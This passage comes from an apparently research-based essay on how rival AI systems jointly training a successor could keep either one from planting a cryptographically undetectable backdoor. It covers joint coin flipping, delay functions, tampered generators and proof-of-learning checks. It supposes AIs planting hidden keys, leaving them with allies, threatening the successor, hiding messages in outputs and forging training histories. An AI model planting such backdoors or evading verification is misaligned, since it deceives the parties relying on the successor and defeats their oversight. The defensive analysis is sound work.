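The parties could instead agree that a failed inspection cancels the merger and the suspect pays a fine. Assume again that planting a backdoor always works unless the inspection catches it, and that the other party is honest. With an advantage of 0.12, planting is worth 98.1 before fines and honesty is worth 59. Planting raises the chance of being fined by only 0.12, so offsetting the difference of 39.1 would take a fine of about 326, or eight times what a party has without a merger. With an advantage of 0.01, the fine would have to be 4,680. An honest party would also have a 5% chance of being fined by mistake. With a fine of 4,680, its average loss would be 234, so nobody would sign. Because both parties built the successor, a failed inspection also would not show which of them to fine.

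### If the inspector is far more capable

A rival AI might be a much better inspector than any human, but that helps it only if the hardness assumption is false.

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that neural networks have solved problems in vision, language and games that once seemed intractable, but have not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme. They don't expect this to change. Cryptographers also studied similar lattice assumptions at length when choosing standards to resist quantum computers. This is good evidence that the problems are hard for human researchers and existing AI systems. It is weaker evidence about an AI that does mathematics far better than either, and such an AI would have strong reason to keep a breakthrough secret. Against such a rival, a planter can't assume that r is close to 1.

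Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have only a slight advantage in detecting the statistically undetectable backdoor. But as Bogdanov and colleagues note, such an inspector could find the planted pattern by exhaustive search. It still couldn't tell whether its rival had cheated, but it could use the pattern or guard against it, so the rival's key would lose its value.

### If the planter has shut down

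Dai's proposal requires the planter to shut down after the transfer, but the planter could first leave its key with an ally or in a simple program. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the planter's friends using such a key. The key is also small. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, the secret pattern is a list of 10,000 plus or minus signs, which fits in 1,250 bytes.

A rival can't do much about this. The parties have promised to hand over all their information, but if one of them planted a backdoor, nobody can verify that it has given up or erased every copy of the secret when they can't even be sure the secret exists.

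Whoever holds the key still has to get an input to the successor. This should be possible, since a successor that manages a large share of the world's resources must take in a great deal of information. Some backdoors are harder to trigger this way than others. Changing every pixel of an image by one brightness level works if the image arrives as a digital file, but a camera pointed at a printed copy would add enough noise to destroy the pattern.

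### If the first use gives the key away

An observer who sees one altered input and its original can work out the key to a backdoor planted through the coins. A signature backdoor doesn't have this drawback, but an inspector with the weights may notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could allow a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues have since achieved both, but only for training procedures that obfuscate every network. If the co-builders refuse obfuscation, the planter must choose, as far as anyone has shown, between a backdoor that inspection might reveal and one that others could copy after seeing it used.

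How much this deters a planter depends on its goal. Tilting thousands of decisions over many years requires the key to stay secret, but a planter that needs only one decision, such as permission for its allies to rewrite the successor, loses little if the key comes out afterwards. And no one will recover the key if the honest party shut down as agreed and left nobody to watch the successor's inputs.

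### Proving presence and proving absence

Someone who plants a backdoor can prove that it exists much more easily than an honest party can prove that there is none. Bogdanov and colleagues describe how to prove that their backdoor is present using two queries and no access to the weights.

1. The planter reveals its secret pattern.
2. The verifier runs the model on an input of all zeros and then on the pattern.
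3. If the two outputs are almost identical, the verifier accepts.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested a layer that compresses 100 inputs into 10 sums. The best pattern that standard search methods found moved the sums almost 200 million times as much as the planted pattern did. If the lattice problem is hard, nobody could have found a pattern as good as the planted one by searching, so somebody must have chosen it before drawing the layer.

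Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using this to establish who trained a model. The trainer could prove its claim by revealing the pattern, but the pattern would then no longer be secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without disclosing it, would let the trainer prove its claim repeatedly. They expect such proofs to be practical here because the check is simple. In a merger, the planter's allies could use the same method to make threats. They could convince the successor, or anyone who depends on it, that they hold a working key, and demand concessions without exposing the key by using it.

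The proof is less useful for accusing someone. A rival that recovers the pattern from an altered input can run the two queries and show that somebody planted it. But if both parties helped draw the layer, each can say that the other did it.

To see why absence is so much harder to prove, imagine a procedure that examines models and certifies some of them as free of backdoors. It is also a test, and its distinguishing advantage is the share of honest models it certifies minus the share of backdoored models it certifies:

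$$P(\text{certified} \mid \text{honest}) - P(\text{certified} \mid \text{backdoored}) \le \varepsilon$$

If the procedure never certifies a backdoored model, it can certify at most a share ε of the honest ones, where ε is the largest advantage the theorem allows. For the Fourier backdoor, ε is negligible for every efficient procedure, so an efficient procedure that never certified a backdoored model would certify almost no honest ones. For a frozen layer that compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 sums, ε is roughly 0.1 before constants, even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. With that ε, a procedure that certified 95% of honest models would also have to certify about 85% of backdoored ones.

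The planter can prove its claim because it has the key, which an inspector can't get from the model. An honest party has no corresponding secret to show and would have to prove that it does *not* know a pattern, which no examination of the weights can establish.

This also means that a rival cannot infer from a party's silence whether it planted a backdoor. Sellers who can prove their goods are sound usually do, so buyers grow suspicious of those who offer no proof. In a merger, only a party that planted a backdoor could use the model to prove anything about one, and it has good reason to wait until its rival has handed over its resources. Before the transfer, then, honest parties and planters alike offer no proof.

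## Drawing the random numbers jointly

A party can't prove that it knows no pattern hidden in the weights, but two rivals can draw the random numbers in a way that gives neither of them a chance to hide one. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to protect a customer whose supplier might tamper with the coins:

- The customer supplies the coins.
- The supplier proves that it sampled the coins properly.
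- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the coins together.

A bank can safely supply the random numbers for its own loan classifier, because it has no reason to plant a backdoor there. Neither rival can safely supply them for a jointly trained successor, because B can use them to plant a backdoor as easily as A can.

A proof of proper sampling has to cover the choice of the seed, the short random string from which a generator produces all the other coins. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) makes the trainer use coins that come from repeatedly hashing a Merkle root, a short fingerprint of a large body of data, so the trainer can't choose the coins directly. But a trainer that controls any of that data could change one comma, get entirely different coins, and repeat this until it gets coins it likes.

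That leaves joint generation, and the rivals can act as the servers themselves.

### Flipping coins at a distance

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) showed how two people who distrust each other can flip a coin without meeting. Its example is a divorced couple in different cities deciding who gets the car. A modern version uses a commitment, a message that fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. Suppose A and B need four random bits.

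1. A picks four bits at random, say 1011, and adds a long random string. It puts both through a hash function and sends B the result. The hash is a short fingerprint, and nobody can efficiently work back from it to the input or find another input that gives the same one.
2. B picks its own four bits, say 0110, and sends them openly.
3. A reveals 1011 and the long string. B hashes them and checks that the fingerprint matches.
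4. Both combine the two strings by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1101.

If A sent 1011 openly in step 1, B could force the result 0000 by replying 1011. Without the long string, B could hash all 16 possible choices and see which one matched.

One honest party is enough to make the result uniform. Whatever A picked, B's 16 possible strings lead to the 16 possible results, once each. For strings a and b of n bits and any result c,

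$$\Pr[a \oplus b = c] = \sum_s \Pr[a = s]\,\Pr[b = s \oplus c] = \sum_s \Pr[a = s]\, 2^{-n} = 2^{-n}$$

This assumes that B chose uniformly and that A chose without knowing b. The same argument protects A if B is the cheat.

With more than two parties, everyone commits before anyone reveals, and each commitment should include its sender's name. Otherwise C could copy A's commitment and later A's answer, and the two identical strings would cancel out.

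Blum used arithmetic instead of a hash. B multiplies two secret primes to get n. A picks a number, squares it, divides by n and sends B the remainder. With n = 77, A might pick 10 and send 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave remainder 23, in two pairs, 10 with 67 and 32 with 45. B guesses which pair A's number belongs to, and the coin is heads if B is right. To cheat, A would have to produce a number from the other pair, but anyone who has one from each pair can find the secret primes, so cheating is as hard as factoring n. For example, 10 + 32 = 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

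Blum suggested a 160-digit n, which was safe in 1981 but isn't now. Later progress in factoring doesn't compromise coins already drawn, because a commitment has to hold only until the exchange ends. A rival that has already made a secret breakthrough could still cheat during the exchange. Unlike a commitment, a backdoor has to stay hidden for as long as its planter wants to use it.

### Quitting after a bad result

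A learns the result before B does, because after step 2 it has both strings. If A doesn't like the result, it can go silent and blame the connection. Blum saw this problem and wanted a judge to force the parties to finish, but rival AIs may not have one.

Suppose A and B flip a single coin together, A wants heads, and B flips alone if A quits. If A quits whenever the joint flip lands tails, its chance of heads rises from 50% to 75%.

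Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties can remove this problem completely. If honest parties always end with the same bit after r rounds, then some cheating strategy moves the other side's chance of heads away from 50% by at least

$$\frac{1}{8r + 2}$$

For 100 rounds, this is about an eighth of a percentage point.

The proof uses the backup result that each party would output if the other quit at a given moment. The two backups are independent before the first message, so they agree only by chance, but they always agree after the last message. The probability of agreement must therefore rise at some point in between, where a party can bias the result by looking at its own backup and deciding whether to quit. Cleve defines 4r + 1 strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias is at least the amount above,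 so at least one achieves it. The cheater needs hardly more computing power than an honest party.

Cleve also describes a protocol that keeps the bias small. The parties flip many coins one after another and take the majority. By quitting, a cheater can spoil at most one coin that it has seen, and that coin decides the majority only if the others split evenly. With 10,001 coins, this happens about once in 125 times. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

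*Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, states that Cleve's limit also applies to larger groups if at least half the members may be malicious. Three rivals can therefore do better than two, as long as no two of them collude.

When the parties draw a whole seed, A gets another draw each time it quits and they start again. If a fraction p of all seeds would suit A, then t draws give it a chance of at most tp of getting one. That chance is far too small for planting the Fourier backdoor, because honestly drawn random numbers almost never fit a key that A chose beforehand. But A could use a few extra draws to get an honest network that happens to favor it. A would have to judge this from the starting weights, because B won't wait for A to train the network before A reveals its string.

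### Making it pointless to quit

The parties could agree that quitting cancels the merger. With the payoffs used earlier, 60 for an honest merger and 40 for none, A would then quit only if it expected less than 40 from the draw. But after A quit, both would still gain from trying again, so the threat to cancel may not be believable.

A deposit that a party loses if it quits is more reliable. An honest party doesn't risk losing it through bad luck, as it would with a fine for failing a statistical inspection. But the parties need someone to hold the deposits. They also need a public record of messages so that neither can falsely claim that the other stopped sending them.

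They could also use a beacon, a public source that publishes fresh random values at set times. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes its training seed from the previous block of a blockchain, a public ledger. Nobody can predict the seed before that block appears, so a trainer that prepared its run in advance fails verification. With a beacon, neither rival has a message to withhold, but both must trust whoever produces the value. A block producer can throw away a block it doesn't like, and a powerful AI might bribe or hack a producer. Combining the beacon with strings from A and B helps only partly. If they reveal their strings before the beacon value appears, its producer can see them before settling on a value. If they reveal them afterwards, one of them can again quit without revealing its string.

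A delay function avoids this problem. It takes a long time to compute, however many processors work on it, because each step needs the result of the one before. One example squares a number billions of times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. A and B publish their strings within a minute of each other and put both into a function that takes a day to compute. Neither knows the result when it decides whether to publish, so neither gains by quitting. Cleve's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that a party can work out its backup result before deciding whether to quit.

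To cheat, a party would have to run the function about 1,440 times as fast as expected. An AI with secret chips might be several times as fast, so the parties should leave a wide margin. With repeated squaring, they must also make sure nobody knows the factors of n, because the factors provide a shortcut.

### From bits to weights

A network with a million weights would use 64 million bits at 64 bits per weight. It is easier to draw a seed of 256 bits and expand it with a cryptographic generator, whose output no efficient test can tell from true randomness. The parties must then turn the bits into draws from the bell curve. The Box–Muller method takes two numbers u and v, each uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

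$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u}\,\cos(2\pi v)$$

For u = 0.5 and v = 0.125, z is about 0.83. NumPy, a widely used Python library, instead divides the bell curve into strips and uses 8 of the 64 bits to choose a strip, one bit for the sign and the other 55 for the position within the strip. The same bits therefore give different weights under the two methods, so a party that could choose the method after the draw could choose between two networks.

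A rigged method of converting the bits into weights is a greater danger, because it can produce backdoored weights even from perfectly uniform bits. One of the two methods that Collins and colleagues wrote for drawing the directions does this. So the parties must settle the method before the draw, keep it short and standard, and read its code.

Ordinary training software is a poor starting point. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined the random number generators in popular libraries. PyTorch uses one generator on ordinary processors and another on graphics chips, so a seed alone doesn't fix the weights. By default, Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" as its seed, while the version of Keras built into TensorFlow picks one of a billion numbers, which is only about 30 bits. A party could examine the starting weights for every seed before negotiations began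 and then propose a recipe that suited it. Prabhu and colleagues found cryptographically secure generators in only two of the libraries, both of which add noise to protect private data.

### Tampered generators

Even an honestly chosen seed gives no protection if someone has tampered with the generator. In the early 2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed to standardise a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator relied on two constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) recounts that researchers doubted the generator's security by 2005 and suspected a backdoor, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme to covertly weaken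 encryption standards.

The two builders' concern is that a random number generator with unexplained constants could give the weights a hidden regularity. They can reduce this risk by choosing a generator that was designed before their conflict and whose constants have a public derivation. Predictable random numbers aren't a problem in themselves, since both builders know the seed.

Dahiya and colleagues also tampered with a generator themselves, to attack randomised smoothing. This method adds noise to a picture thousands of times, counts how often a classifier changes its answer, and calculates the largest change to the picture that the answer can withstand. They altered NumPy's generator so that, in the strongest version of one attack, every noise value was positive. Among the pictures that the classifier labelled the same way with and without tampering, this exaggerated that limit by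 more than half for 28% and by a factor of 81 in the worst case. They report that the official US test suite for random number generators, with its default settings, did not detect their attacks.

Averaging the noise would have exposed this version, but even better tests would miss some backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues applied a standard normality test to a planted layer with 100 inputs and 30 sums, and none of its rows looked unusual. The parties therefore can't let one side supply the random numbers and rely on testing them afterwards.

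### Every place where training uses coins

If the parties jointly draw only the starting weights, someone planting a backdoor can use the random numbers from another part of training. Prabhu and colleagues collected the known attacks on several parts of training.

| Part of training | What the coins decide | What control of the coins allows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The first value of each weight | Slower training, lower accuracy |
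| Data order | Which examples the network sees at each step | Backdoors, unfair treatment of some groups, slower training |
| Data augmentation | How to crop, flip or recolour each picture | Backdoors that leave accuracy intact |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network to switch off for a step | Poor performance on chosen classes |

The backdoors of 2022 and July 2026 add a more serious entry for starting weights that training leaves unchanged.

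Reinforcement learning also uses random numbers. The AI tries actions partly at random, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Whoever controls the draws can decide which actions the AI tries. A language model also picks its words partly at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that someone can hide messages in a model's output by choosing these draws, or by restarting until the right draw appears. The successor may still use random numbers this way after training, so the parties should also agree on where those will come from.

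One seed can supply the random numbers for every part of the run if the generator labels each use, for example "dropout, step 5,000". But once the seed is public, both parties can predict every later number. A party that still controls something during the run, such as the tasks on which the successor practises, could adapt it to those numbers. Drawing a new seed at intervals would limit this.

### What a joint draw guarantees

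Suppose the parties fix the recipe R, then draw random numbers r that are uniform even given everything either party knew beforehand, and then train exactly as agreed. The successor θ = Train(R, r) then comes from the honest distribution, and nobody has planted anything through the choice of r.

The words "whatever either party knew beforehand" are essential because, to plant the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, a party must draw the first layer to fit a pattern it has already chosen. If the parties draw the coins jointly, either can still choose a pattern beforehand, but the layer is independent of that pattern, which removes this backdoor completely.

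Drawing the random numbers jointly removes all suspicion about how they were chosen, and nobody has to examine the weights. Passing an inspection hardly lowers suspicion. If the parties use ordinary commitments and expand a short seed, the joint draw's guarantee holds only against parties that can't break the cryptography. The guarantee also covers only the random numbers, so a party could still ignore them during training or hide something in the data or the architecture.

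### Searching for a recipe after the draw

Suppose A can still change the recipe once it knows the coins. It might ask to remove some faulty documents from the training data. If it can keep or drop each of 20 documents, it has 2²⁰ recipes to choose from, about a million. More generally, if A has 2ᵏ recipes and each would give a network with some desired property with probability p, then

$$\Pr[\text{at least one recipe works}] \le 2^k p$$

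A has regained about k bits of influence. With k = 20, A can make it more likely than not that the network has a property found in only one network in a million.

A has to test each recipe it tries. It can check a property of the starting weights almost instantly, but checking a property of the finished successor might take a full training run, and nobody could do a million of those. A could test the recipes on small copies and hope that the results carry over. If A can rewrite a megabyte of data, k is about 8 million and the limit is too loose to constrain A. A could then work towards the result it wants instead of searching for it.

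Both parties should sign a hash of the complete recipe before the draw, and any later change, however small, should require a new draw. The parties should also limit the number of redraws, since a party that can force ten of them sees eleven draws and gains up to 3.5 bits of influence over the result. Training runs sometimes crash for innocent reasons, so the recipe should require crashed runs to restart with the same seed.

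A joint draw can't remove weaknesses that arise by chance. An honestly drawn compressing layer still has patterns that hardly change its sums, though neither party knows one at the start. If an ally of one party later discovers a much faster way to search for these patterns, that ally gains the same kind of power as someone who had planted a backdoor. Other weaknesses can be exploited without such a discovery. For example, the altered pictures of Eggen and colleagues fool some clean networks.

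## Proving that the agreed training was run

Drawing the random numbers r jointly protects two rivals, A and B, only if the training then uses them. If the training runs on A's computers, A could use different numbers or secretly add examples to the data partway through, and still deliver a network that looks like any other. B therefore needs evidence that the delivered weights θ are the ones that the agreed recipe R produces with r. This is much easier to check than the absence of a backdoor. R and r determine a single correct list of weights, so B does not have to judge from the network itself whether A tampered with it.

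### Running the training twice

B can repeat the training from the signed recipe and the coins, then compare the resulting weights with A's. If every bit matches, A delivered what the agreed training produces, whatever else A computed in private. The comparison doesn't rely on a hardness assumption, so a more intelligent rival can't defeat it.

The parties must settle every detail of the training before it begins. Under *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, they publish fingerprints of the starting model and the data, together with the optimiser, loss function, batch size, preprocessing and stopping rule. The trainer and the checkers can then both work out the order of the batches in advance.

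Repeating the run doubles the cost of training. A bank that hires a firm because it can't afford to train a model can't afford this either, but for rival AIs about to stake everything they own, it may be the cheapest protection available. B can't repeat the run if only A has enough chips. Repetition also can't verify data that comes from outside during the run. If the successor practises on live websites, B can replay A's record of what the websites returned, but it has to trust that the record is accurate.

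B needs to recompute very little to guard against the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues planted through the random coins. Those backdoors sit in a first layer that training never changes, so B can expand the joint seed into weights and compare them with that layer, which takes seconds.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

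Graphics chips (GPUs) divide long sums among many small processors, and different models of chip divide them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that software settings can make one type of chip repeat its own results, but can't make an NVIDIA H100 produce the same results as an older V100. The differences between their results grow over many training steps, and two networks with similar accuracy can end up making very different predictions. If B repeated A's training on a different type of chip and got a different network, B wouldn't know whether A had cheated.

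If both sides use the same type of chip with the right settings, the problem largely goes away. Otherwise, they can use software that fixes the order of every sum, such as RepOps, a library of common machine learning operations described in *Verde* (2025). B can also imitate A's chip, and only needs to know which GPU A used. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units bit for bit on an ordinary processor, and it matched the chips in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

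Another remedy is controlled rounding. Both sides compute with more digits than they need and then round to fewer. Rounding usually removes small differences, since 1.2361 and 1.2362 both become 1.24. Differences remain only near a rounding boundary, where 1.2349 becomes 1.23 and 1.2351 becomes 1.24. So A records which way it rounded in the close cases, and B follows the record.

According to *Hawkeye*, storing these decisions takes a lot of space. A more serious problem for rivals is that each close case gives A a choice between two values, and B can't tell an honest choice from a calculated one. Because a long run contains a huge number of close cases, A would regain the sort of influence it has when it can still edit the recipe after seeing the coins. Rivals should prefer a method that leaves A nothing to choose, even if it slows the training down.

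### Checking a sample of the run

If B can't repeat the whole run, it can repeat parts of it. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. A recent version, *SciCheck* (2026), works like this:

1. A divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, it saves the weights at the start and at the end, the state of the optimiser and the list of batches.
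2. After each pass through the data, A publishes one fingerprint that covers all the segments in that pass.
3. Only then does a random draw pick the segments to check. The draw can use the next block of a blockchain, so A can't know the result in advance.
4. B runs the chosen segments again and compares the results with the weights A saved.

A can delete the segments that the draw didn't pick, so it never has to store much more than one pass. B should also confirm that each segment starts with exactly the weights that the previous one ended with, or A could swap networks between segments. With exact arithmetic, B only has to compare fingerprints to confirm this.

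If the run has N segments, A has altered m of them and B checks k at random, the chance that B catches A is

$$1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

If B checks k of the N segments at random, its chance of catching a single altered segment is exactly k/N. When B checks 100 segments out of 10,000, it has a 1% chance of catching a single alteration, about a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten, and about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300.

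These odds are good against a planter who poisons the data, because poisoning usually affects many steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds on this with software that keeps a signed record of every update, including fingerprints of the weights before and after, and replays a random 1% of the updates. With this software, training a language model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests, the software detected almost every case of data tampering large enough to poison a model.

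But A can plant a backdoor without poisoning the data. It can train honestly, replace the weights once with its own version, and then resume honest training. A check of 1% of the updates will miss that replacement 99 times out of 100.

The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine. They assume that the trainer can't forge or modify this program, which is reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but a lot to assume when the trainer is an AI much better than people at reverse-engineering software. They also describe a version that replaces the scrambled program with a cryptographic proof, which would be safer but slower.

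*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) moves the replay into trusted hardware, chips designed to run a program without letting the machine's owner interfere. It saves space by storing results only at the boundaries between blocks of layers and steps, and recomputing the rest when needed. Even so, a 14-billion-parameter model needed 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training samples, according to the survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At that rate, a million samples would fill roughly 90 to 150 terabytes. The parties would also have to trust whoever made the chips.

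#### How many checks deter a cheat

With exact arithmetic, an honest party never fails a check, so the parties can agree on a severe penalty without the risk of false alarms that spoils fines based on inspecting the weights. Take the payoffs used earlier, where an honest merger is worth 60 to A and a successful backdoor 110. The worst penalty available is to take everything A has, which leaves it with 0. If p is the chance of being caught, A gains nothing by cheating when

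$$110(1 - p) \le 60$$

This requires p to be at least about 45%, so B must recompute nearly half the run to deter a single altered segment. A 1% sample is far too small, and if B has to recompute half the run, it might as well recompute all of it.

### Attacks on proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning was meant to settle disputes over ownership, so its attackers have mostly been people trying to claim a model they stole. They have the final weights and need a false training history that ends in those weights. Someone who has planted a backdoor in a network needs the same kind of false history.

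*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes up the intermediate checkpoints, then slightly alters training examples so that a training step on them leads from one false checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that exploit two weaknesses in how verifiers check. Verifiers must accept small errors to allow for rounding differences, so an attacker can split the fake training run into steps so small that each falls within the allowance. The original scheme also rechecked the largest updates, so an attacker could make a few large updates honestly and fake the others.

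Rivals can block all three tricks if they prepare properly. Altering the examples fails if A has already signed a fingerprint of the data. Taking tiny steps fails if the recipe sets the number of steps and the comparison is exact. A random draw made after the commitment prevents A from guessing which updates B will check. *SciCheck* makes such a draw, but it measures the distance between the recomputed and saved weights relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Because this leaves some room for small errors, rivals should insist that the recomputed weights match the saved ones bit for bit.

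### Settling a disagreement

Suppose both parties run the whole training and get different weights. B knows that something is wrong, but a judge or whoever holds the deposits doesn't know whom to blame. Refereed delegation, which *Verde* applies to machine learning, can settle this with very little work for the referee.

1. Both parties record a fingerprint of the weights after every step.
2. They compare fingerprints from the middle of the run. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half; if not, it lies in the first. They keep halving until they find a step that both began with the same weights and ended with different ones. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons.
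3. They list the operations within that step and halve again. For 10,000 operations, this takes another 14 comparisons.
4. The referee takes the one operation still in dispute, such as a multiplication of two matrices, runs it on the inputs that both parties accept, and sees who was right.

The referee needs almost no computing power and no knowledge of machine learning, so a simple device that both sides have examined could serve as the referee. Xia and colleagues note that the method needs only one honest party among those who run the training. In a merger, each side can rely on its own honesty, and if A and B both cheat in the same way, neither has deceived the other.

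Refereed disputes also need the parties' arithmetic to match exactly, because otherwise the search will stop at the first harmless difference in rounding. They don't reduce the parties' computing either, since each must still run the full training. But they let the referee assign blame, which inspecting the finished weights can't do, and this makes a deposit or a fine enforceable.

### Proofs that are quicker to check

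In theory, B can check the training without repeating any of it. For example, suppose A claims that Z is the product of two matrices X and Y, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing Z takes about 69 billion multiplications. B can instead pick a random list of numbers u and compare X(Yu) with Zu, which takes about 50 million. If Z is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to whole computations. To begin, A commits to every intermediate value. The sumcheck method then reduces a claim about a very long sum to a series of short exchanges, 30 of them for a billion terms. Random questions in these exchanges expose a false claim with near certainty. For functions that aren't sums and products, A shows that each pair of input and output appears in a published table. Succinct proofs are short and quick to check, and zero-knowledge proofs also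 hide the data and the weights.

The early systems worked only for small models. In 2023, *zkDL* proved a training update for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists performance figures for several other early systems, including Kaizen, which in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier of similar size. The systems of 2025 and 2026 handle much larger language models, but they prove less about them.

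| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.63 MB |
| *VeriLoRA* (2025) | One step of fine-tuning on one sample | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | Commitments of 136–233 MB |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | Steps of fine-tuning, combined into one proof | Not reported, according to Xia and colleagues | 17–31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the final proof |
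| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB |

The largest model in any of these training proofs has 13 billion parameters. That proof, from *VeriLoRA*, covers LoRA fine-tuning, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small added matrices. No work in Xia and colleagues' survey proves the full training of a language model this large.

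Xia and colleagues also ran *VeriLoRA* themselves. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), proving one training step took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as running the step. At that rate, a run of 100,000 such steps would take about 38 minutes, and proving it on one GPU would take 293 days. Many GPUs could share the work, but the total GPU time would stay the same.

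Checking was also slow. Xia and colleagues needed 39.7 seconds to verify the proof, while *VeriLoRA* reports 2.23 seconds for the same model. The step itself takes about 0.02 seconds on their GPU, so by either measurement B would get its answer much sooner by rerunning it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* folds the proofs of 10,000 steps into one that a laptop can check in 132 milliseconds. If those figures hold for large models, proofs would be useful to a party with little computing power.

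Co-builders who share all their information gain little from the zero-knowledge part. A proof also brings back a hardness assumption that repeating the training avoids. *VeriLoRA* is secure only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so a rival that secretly had one could forge proofs. Xia and colleagues say proofs based on hash functions would plausibly resist such an attack, but they found none that handles a large language model from end to end.

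Software errors are another risk. Xia and colleagues found that in a version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs, changing only the weights didn't make the proof fail. The mathematics was sound, but the code never tied the weights to the claim, so a cheater could have used any weights.

Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving the training by having the trainer prove only how well the finished model predicts some test texts. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. This doesn't help against an undetectable backdoor, which ordinary texts won't reveal.

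### Verification between rival states

States that want to enforce a treaty on AI face a harder version of this problem because they won't show each other their weights or data. Researchers who study this version don't consider any of these methods ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both proof-of-learning and cryptographic proofs of training as "requires R&D". It also finds a large but narrowing gap between the trusted hardware that cloud companies use and hardware that could withstand attacks by a state with physical access to the chips.

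*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that states rerun a small part of a training record in a data centre they both trust. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that the work will take between one and six years. The main uncertainty it identifies is whether a different record could produce the same weights, which might let a state show inspectors a harmless history and hide the real one. Co-builders don't have this problem, because if the agreed recipe and the joint coins produce θ, then θ is the right network, even if another record would also produce it.

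Xia and colleagues describe a more ambitious blueprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training* (2026). It calls for fingerprinting the training as it happens and monitoring the traffic between machines, but devices that can do this at full network speed remain an open problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) conclude that verification research is well suited to cooperation between rivals. They also warn that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built infrastructure, and the tools for verifying a successor would be an obvious target.

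Rival AIs that are willing to share everything can skip most of this and use the oldest method, which is to run the training again on their own machines.

### Supplying computing power and supplying expertise

Even a perfect check shows only that A followed the training recipe. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about proofs of training. They say such proofs work when the provider contributes only computing power, but they call the problem "considerably harder" when the provider also contributes expertise, and leave that case for future work.

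If the bank designs its own loan classifier and rents computers to train it, it needs a proof that the training went as planned. But if it asks the firm to choose the data, the architecture and the training method, the firm can add some doctored loan applications to the data, or recommend a final step that obfuscates the network, and then follow its own plan exactly. Every proof will be valid, and if the bank reruns the training, it will get exactly the same backdoor.

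A backdoor is easier to miss when the agreed training is fine-tuning. A proof in the style of *VeriLoRA* covers the small matrices that training adds and takes the original model as given. If A supplied that model with a backdoor already in it, the proof would still be correct, and the backdoor might well survive. Rivals should therefore check the training back to the random starting weights.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a proof of training as showing that a model was trained by some public algorithm. B can read a public algorithm before agreeing to it and reject any part it doesn't understand, although it may have to accept a worse successor if A is the better engineer. This works for a few thousand lines of code, but the training data are much harder to check. They may run to terabytes, and the documents that create a backdoor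 can look as ordinary as the rest.

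## Dividing control of the training between the parties

The parties can try to keep backdoors out of the training recipe by dividing control of it, so that neither decides anything important alone. How they should divide it depends on how much of the training someone must control to plant a backdoor.

### What control of one part can achieve

Researchers have planted backdoors through six parts of the training, in most cases without touching the others:

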